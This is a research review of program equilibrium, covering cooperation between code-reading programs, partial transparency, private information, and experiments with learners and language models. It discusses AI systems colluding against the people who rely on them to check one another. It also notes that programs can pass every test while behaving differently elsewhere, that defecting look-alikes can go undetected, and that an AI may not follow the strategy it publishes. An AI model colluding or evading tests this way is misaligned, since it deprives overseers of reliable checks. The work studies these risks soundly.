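A country could leave its army at home, but if it did so alone, its neighbour would invade and it would get −5. So each country tells its representative that, if the other country gives the same instruction, the representative must do without an army and bargain as though a clash of demands still reduced each country's payoff by 3. The representatives then face the same numbers as before and should make the same choices. But when both demand the desert, there are no armies to fight, and each country gets 1. Every other result is unchanged.

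The countries don't need to know how often their representatives would have clashed. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, there would have been a war one time in 16. In that case, the instructions raise each country's average from 0.75 to 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs in equilibrium can carry out any such improvement if ordinary bargaining already gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. They assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is demanding because representatives have to treat a clash they know to be harmless as if it were a war, so their pay or programmed goals must make them care about it.

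There may also be several safe improvements, which brings back part of the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this with programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default and a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on what the other program would accept. If the defaults clash and the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise the programs follow their defaults. For example, if a third slot worth 1 to each person were available, the two assistants could demand their favourite slots by default but accept the third if those demands clash.

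DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, no player loses by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the scheduling example, the minimum is 1 for each player, instead of 0.

The method cannot guarantee more than this minimum in general, and in this Prisoner's Dilemma the guarantee is worthless. The outcome where only one player cooperates is efficient, because any change that helps the cooperator hurts the defector. The minimum is therefore −1, which is less than the 0 each player gets from mutual defection. The players could still renegotiate from 0 to 2 each, but only if both programs accept that outcome. The theorem also requires that players can read each other's programs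 exactly and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe improvements based on promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. These might still work where players can't read each other's code.

### Code that players can only partly understand

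Real players usually know each other only partly. They may be able to test a program but not see its code, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. Under full transparency, all the probability is on the right program, and with no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits.

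A version of DUPOC adapted to this setting checks each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it can prove will cooperate. It cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, such as 80%. Unlike the original, this version is exploitable. A defector that produces the same belief as a likely cooperator gets 3, while the adapted DUPOC gets −1.

Duclaux and colleagues also identify when partial transparency achieves nothing. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program the player submits and whatever belief it receives, the player could replace it with one that takes any chosen action and that the opponent cannot tell apart from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria (those in which players don't randomise over programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

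In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves mutual defection as the only equilibrium outcome. If two programs were cooperating, player 1 could switch to a look-alike that defects. Player 2's program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so player 1 would get 3 instead of 2.

Neural networks may come close to meeting this condition even when their owners publish everything. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions, and a rival can read them all and still not know whether the network will cooperate. The rival will notice if a weight changes, so an identity check still works between exact copies. But if the rival can't work out what the change does, its belief about the network's behaviour stays the same, and the owner can switch to a defecting network without being punished.

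Testing the network only partly solves this. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a program can behave well on every test input and differently on all others. Tests deter defection only if the program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add that players must show that the code they shared actually governs their behaviour. They doubt that separately trained networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate.

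Critch and colleagues are more hopeful that their results could apply beyond programs that search for formal proofs. They argue that a system mainly needs to be able to represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about the resources those derivations require, all of which they consider part of general intelligence. A system with these abilities would still need a description of its opponent that it could reason about. Duclaux and colleagues expect research on the internal workings of networks to help provide one.

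Imperfect detection can be enough to deter defection. Suppose a program detects the other player's switch to defection with probability d, defects in response, and never raises a false alarm. The player who switches averages 3(1 − d), which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation if d is at least one third. False alarms would raise that threshold, because a player who might be punished anyway has less to lose by defecting.

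### Private information

Two sides can also fight because one knows something the other does not. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a country that offers its neighbour a share of some disputed territory without knowing how strong the neighbour's army is. If the country thinks the army is probably weak, it offers little, and a strong neighbour goes to war. The neighbour could prevent the war by letting inspectors verify its strength, but it refuses because they would also discover a weak point in its defences that would make a surprise attack worthwhile.

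DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. The neighbour's program would reveal the information only to a program committed to offering the agreed split and not exploiting the weak point. They prove that such programs can support any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player expects at least what they would get if the others punished them. This includes peaceful outcomes that ordinary disclosure can't secure.

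The programs in this proof recognise each other exactly, which makes them as fragile as Tennenholtz's identity check. So DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend Oesterheld's simulation method, in which programs cooperate unconditionally with a small probability e. A player can then gain by switching programs, but by at most [(1 − e)⁻² − 1] times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff when e is 0.01.

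Sharing code may let a rival read private information directly from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the AI systems could inspect each other inside a sealed computer that releases only their decisions and whatever they agreed to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem requires.

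### People outside the agreement

Program equilibrium depends only on the payoffs of the players who submit programs. Suppose mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers a bystander's payoff by 5. The players still get 2 each and neither gains by switching programs, but the three people together have a net loss of 1. Similarly, two countries might keep a truce by dividing a third country's land. If people rely on AI systems to check one another, cooperation between those systems can be collusion against the people.

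One remedy is to give the people affected a place in the game, as ARCHES proposes with human-compatible equilibria. Another is to restrict what the systems can learn about each other. The reasoning behind the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues implies that no pure equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma would involve mutual cooperation if even one system could always switch to defecting without the other detecting it. But the same restriction would prevent rival systems from using readable code to maintain a truce, so designers would have to decide which systems should be able to read each other's code.

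## What happens when programs and language models play open-source games?

A cooperative program equilibrium is useful only if players find it. Researchers have studied what happens in practice by running tournaments, training simple learners and asking language models to write the programs.

### A tournament of human-written programs

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Each of the 21 programs played a single round against every other. The three highest scorers ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than cooperate.

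Luck played a large part, since there was only one round per pairing. When a participant ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner dropped to third on average. The new leader cooperated with unconditional cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that tried to simulate it could exceed the ten-second limit for choosing a move and lose points. Only the winner received a prize, which gave entrants a reason to care more about beating each other than about getting a high payoff. Still, readable code wasn't enough to make a group of interested amateurs cooperate.

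### Learners that can predict each other

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested whether cooperation could emerge from learning instead of design. Two learners repeatedly play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 0. Four probabilities describe each learner: how often it predicts the opponent's move before acting, and how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without predicting. Each learner must act without predicting with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Oesterheld's simulation program also sometimes acts without predicting, and it is one of the strategies they could learn.

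Plain learners, which adjust their probabilities to raise their own payoff, always end up defecting, even if they start out close to Oesterheld's program. Against an opponent that nearly always copies, cooperating unconditionally is slightly better than copying, because it avoids rounds of retaliation. The learners therefore copy less and less, which removes the other side's reason to cooperate.

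Hutter got a different result with learners that take into account how their own changes will affect the opponent's next change. After 1,000 steps, pairs of these learners averaged a score of about 29, where mutual cooperation would earn 30. Only the plain learners failed to converge on cooperation, although *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites Hutter's work as showing that transparent learners do not converge on it.

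The same methods did much worse in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. In one pairing, the learner that assumed its opponent would make larger changes averaged 33 and the other averaged 9.8. With a simplified version of the learning rule, each learner could expect the other to swerve, and both went straight. Bargaining between readable programs can fail because of the same race to commit.

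### How strongly must players respond to each other?

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) identifies a condition under which even plain learners move towards cooperation. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither player's behaviour depends on the other's number, just as if their code were hidden.

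Suppose both numbers are 0, so each player cooperates half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, their chance of cooperating rises by a small amount x, and player 2's rises by γx. With the payoffs used here, player 1 gains 3γx − x, which is positive when γ is above 1/3. Todorov and colleagues used payoffs that put the threshold at 3/7, and their simulated learners switched from defection to cooperation very close to that value.

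Learners can also settle on cooperation that is not an equilibrium. With γ at 0.7, they climb to θ = 5 and cooperate almost always. But a player who jumped to θ = −4 would cooperate only 38% of the time while the other still cooperated 90%. With the payoffs used here, that player would average 3 × 0.90 − 0.38 = 2.32 instead of 2. The learners miss this because they move in small steps and the first steps down from 5 lower their payoff, but a designer who compared all the options would find it. When Todorov and colleagues raised γ to 1.5, the cooperative end point passed their equilibrium test.

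In these simulations the researchers set γ, so the players could not choose to ignore each other. In another experiment, the players also had to learn how strongly to respond. They cooperated if they started with a coupling of 1.5, but did not reliably learn to cooperate if they started at zero. Gradual learning may therefore maintain conditional cooperation more easily than it produces it.

### Which programs survive competition?

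Duclaux and colleagues asked which programs would do well if the useful ones already existed. Their main library contains eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They worked out the result of every pairing, using the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and −1. Two of DUPOC's results depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths, so they first assumed that the necessary proofs were too long for DUPOC to find, and later repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption.

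If players can randomise over the eight programs, there are 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points of the full set of equilibria. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Chance of mutual cooperation | Average payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 61% | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 0% | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DUPOC with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. Two more programs in the library help explain the 1/9 figure. TitForTatBot cooperates with exactly the programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. OBot cooperates only with the unconditional cooperator, so it can exploit TitForTatBot.

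Suppose player 2 submits the unconditional cooperator with probability 2/3, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DUPOC with probability 1/9. Player 1 averages 3 × 2/3 = 2 by always defecting and 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2 by submitting OBot. Neither beats the 2 that player 1 can get by cooperating. If player 2 used DUPOC with a probability below 1/9, at least one of them would average more than 2, however player 2 divided the remaining probability between the other two programs.

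Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows if it earns more than average. Every population that started with random shares of the eight programs reached full cooperation, partly because DUPOC loses nothing to a defector. If a share s of the population is DUPOC and everyone else always defects, DUPOC averages 2s and the defectors average 0, so DUPOC spreads.

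In most populations, DUPOC ended up coexisting with TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator. All three earn a payoff of 2 once everyone cooperates, so competition no longer favours the one hardest to exploit. If DUPOC's share later fell too low by chance, exploiters could return.

The result largely held when Duclaux and colleagues changed the set of programs. Every population reached full cooperation in three of the four libraries, and 97.5% did in the fourth, which had ten programs. With the opposite assumption about proof lengths, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation. But every population started with some DUPOC, so the simulations provide little evidence about whether designers would come up with such a program.

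### What if programs see only part of the code?

Duclaux and colleagues ran the same competition with programs that receive only a belief about which opponent they face. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Each program also had a caution level, the probability it must assign to facing a suitable opponent before it cooperates. The beliefs came from similarities in either the programs' behavior or their code.

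Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution level of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution level | Transparency needed, beliefs based on behaviour | Transparency needed, beliefs based on code |
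|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency when beliefs were based on behaviour. In those ranges, some partly cooperative equilibria existed and populations cycled without settling. With the opposite assumption about proof lengths, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The sharp jump may therefore be specific to these programs and assumptions. If it is more general, people who want to prevent collusion between AI systems could get little warning as the systems learn more about each other.

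### Can language models read and write the programs?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models understand strategic code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering 87.6% correctly. It scored 88.0% when the researchers removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string. The model was therefore not just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models made more mistakes on strategies that use randomness.

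Scores over 80% are well above the one-third detection rate that can be enough to deter defection, but the test differs from an open-source game. Nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader, and the test covers how a program treats an unconditional cooperator, while a player needs to know how the program will treat them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a game and could read the opposing program while it ran. Over ten rounds of revision, the models received the results and their opponent's code, then wrote new programs. The researchers repeated each match-up ten times.

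The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the other player takes one, so cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone. Some models were told only to maximise their payoff. Others were told to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group was allowed to deceive.

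All three types generally scored best against the cooperative type, and the selfish and deceptive models took moderate advantage of it. Being allowed to deceive helped little, since the deceptive models did not substantially outscore their opponents. The selfish models did best in the Coin Game, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied by match-up.

The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first round of revision, and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the models settled on variants of tit for tat that respond to the opponent's past moves. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if all code is hidden, so the results don't show how much readable code contributed to cooperation.

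To see which type would win in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner put the average payoffs into the same kind of population model that Duclaux and colleagues used. The selfish type took over completely in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the model compares only three sets of instructions, so it doesn't rule out that a player could gain by submitting some other program.

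All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at working with code. For example, agents built on Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues. The work took about two months, and people designed the definitions and the statements to prove. This suggests that language models are becoming able to reason formally about other programs in practice, but it doesn't show that they would do so well during a game.

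### Strategies in plain English

If a language model is going to analyse the opponent's program anyway, players could submit a description of their strategy instead of code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested this with nine short documents. In each round, one player, the "dictator", has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps them all. The other player makes no choice, but the dictator's decision can depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied.

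Glass assumes that each extra unit matters less the more a player has, so a payoff of v units is worth ln(1 + v). If two players each take a turn as dictator, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
| **Player takes** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

The top scorer, "Mirror", shares if and only if the other player would share with it. It got 59.1 points in total, compared with 48.1 for a strategy that always shares and 40.4 for one that always takes. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78, so the results depend little on which of these models reads the documents.

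When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule allows either both players to share or both to take. DUPOC resolves this kind of circularity through Löb's theorem, but here the language model just chose sharing. As Glass points out, that choice came from the interpreter, not the strategy. A more suspicious interpreter could have made the same two documents defect.

Two strategies meant to support cooperation also ended up punishing each other, because they treat unconditional sharers differently. "Cooperation coalition" takes from anyone who is generous to exploiters, including unconditional sharers. "Chivalry" treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from the coalition, which takes from it in turn. In Glass's population model with strong competition, about 80% of random starting mixes led to a population that included the coalition and almost no unconditional sharers.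 The other 20% led to a population in which Chivalry protected unconditional sharers. Nearly everyone shared in both populations.

The language model acted as a referee and carried out each document faithfully, so no player could promise to share and then take. But an AI system that publishes a description of its own strategy might not follow it.

### From small programs to real AI systems

An equilibrium among eight programs or nine documents only means that no player gains by switching to another one on the list, but real players can write something new. Glass notes that for any strategy, somebody could write another that recognises it exactly and treats it differently from all others, so no strategy can be best against everything.

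The payoffs are also simple and known to everyone, and most of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is an obvious goal. Hutter's learners had far more trouble in chicken, where each side prefers a different equilibrium. The same is often true in disputes over territory or resources, and a test with unequal bargains and uncertain payoffs would be better evidence about them.

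The largest gap is between the submitted programs and the AI systems that people might want to make peaceful. When Kimi K2 plays, its opponent reads a short Python program, not Kimi K2's weights. Owners could do the same by having their AI systems hand a decision to a short program that both sides can check. That might work for a simple trade, but it is hard to see how a short program could handle a long negotiation or a military crisis. For those, the players would need to predict how the full systems behave, and none of these experiments tests whether one large neural network can predict another's behaviour by reading its weights.
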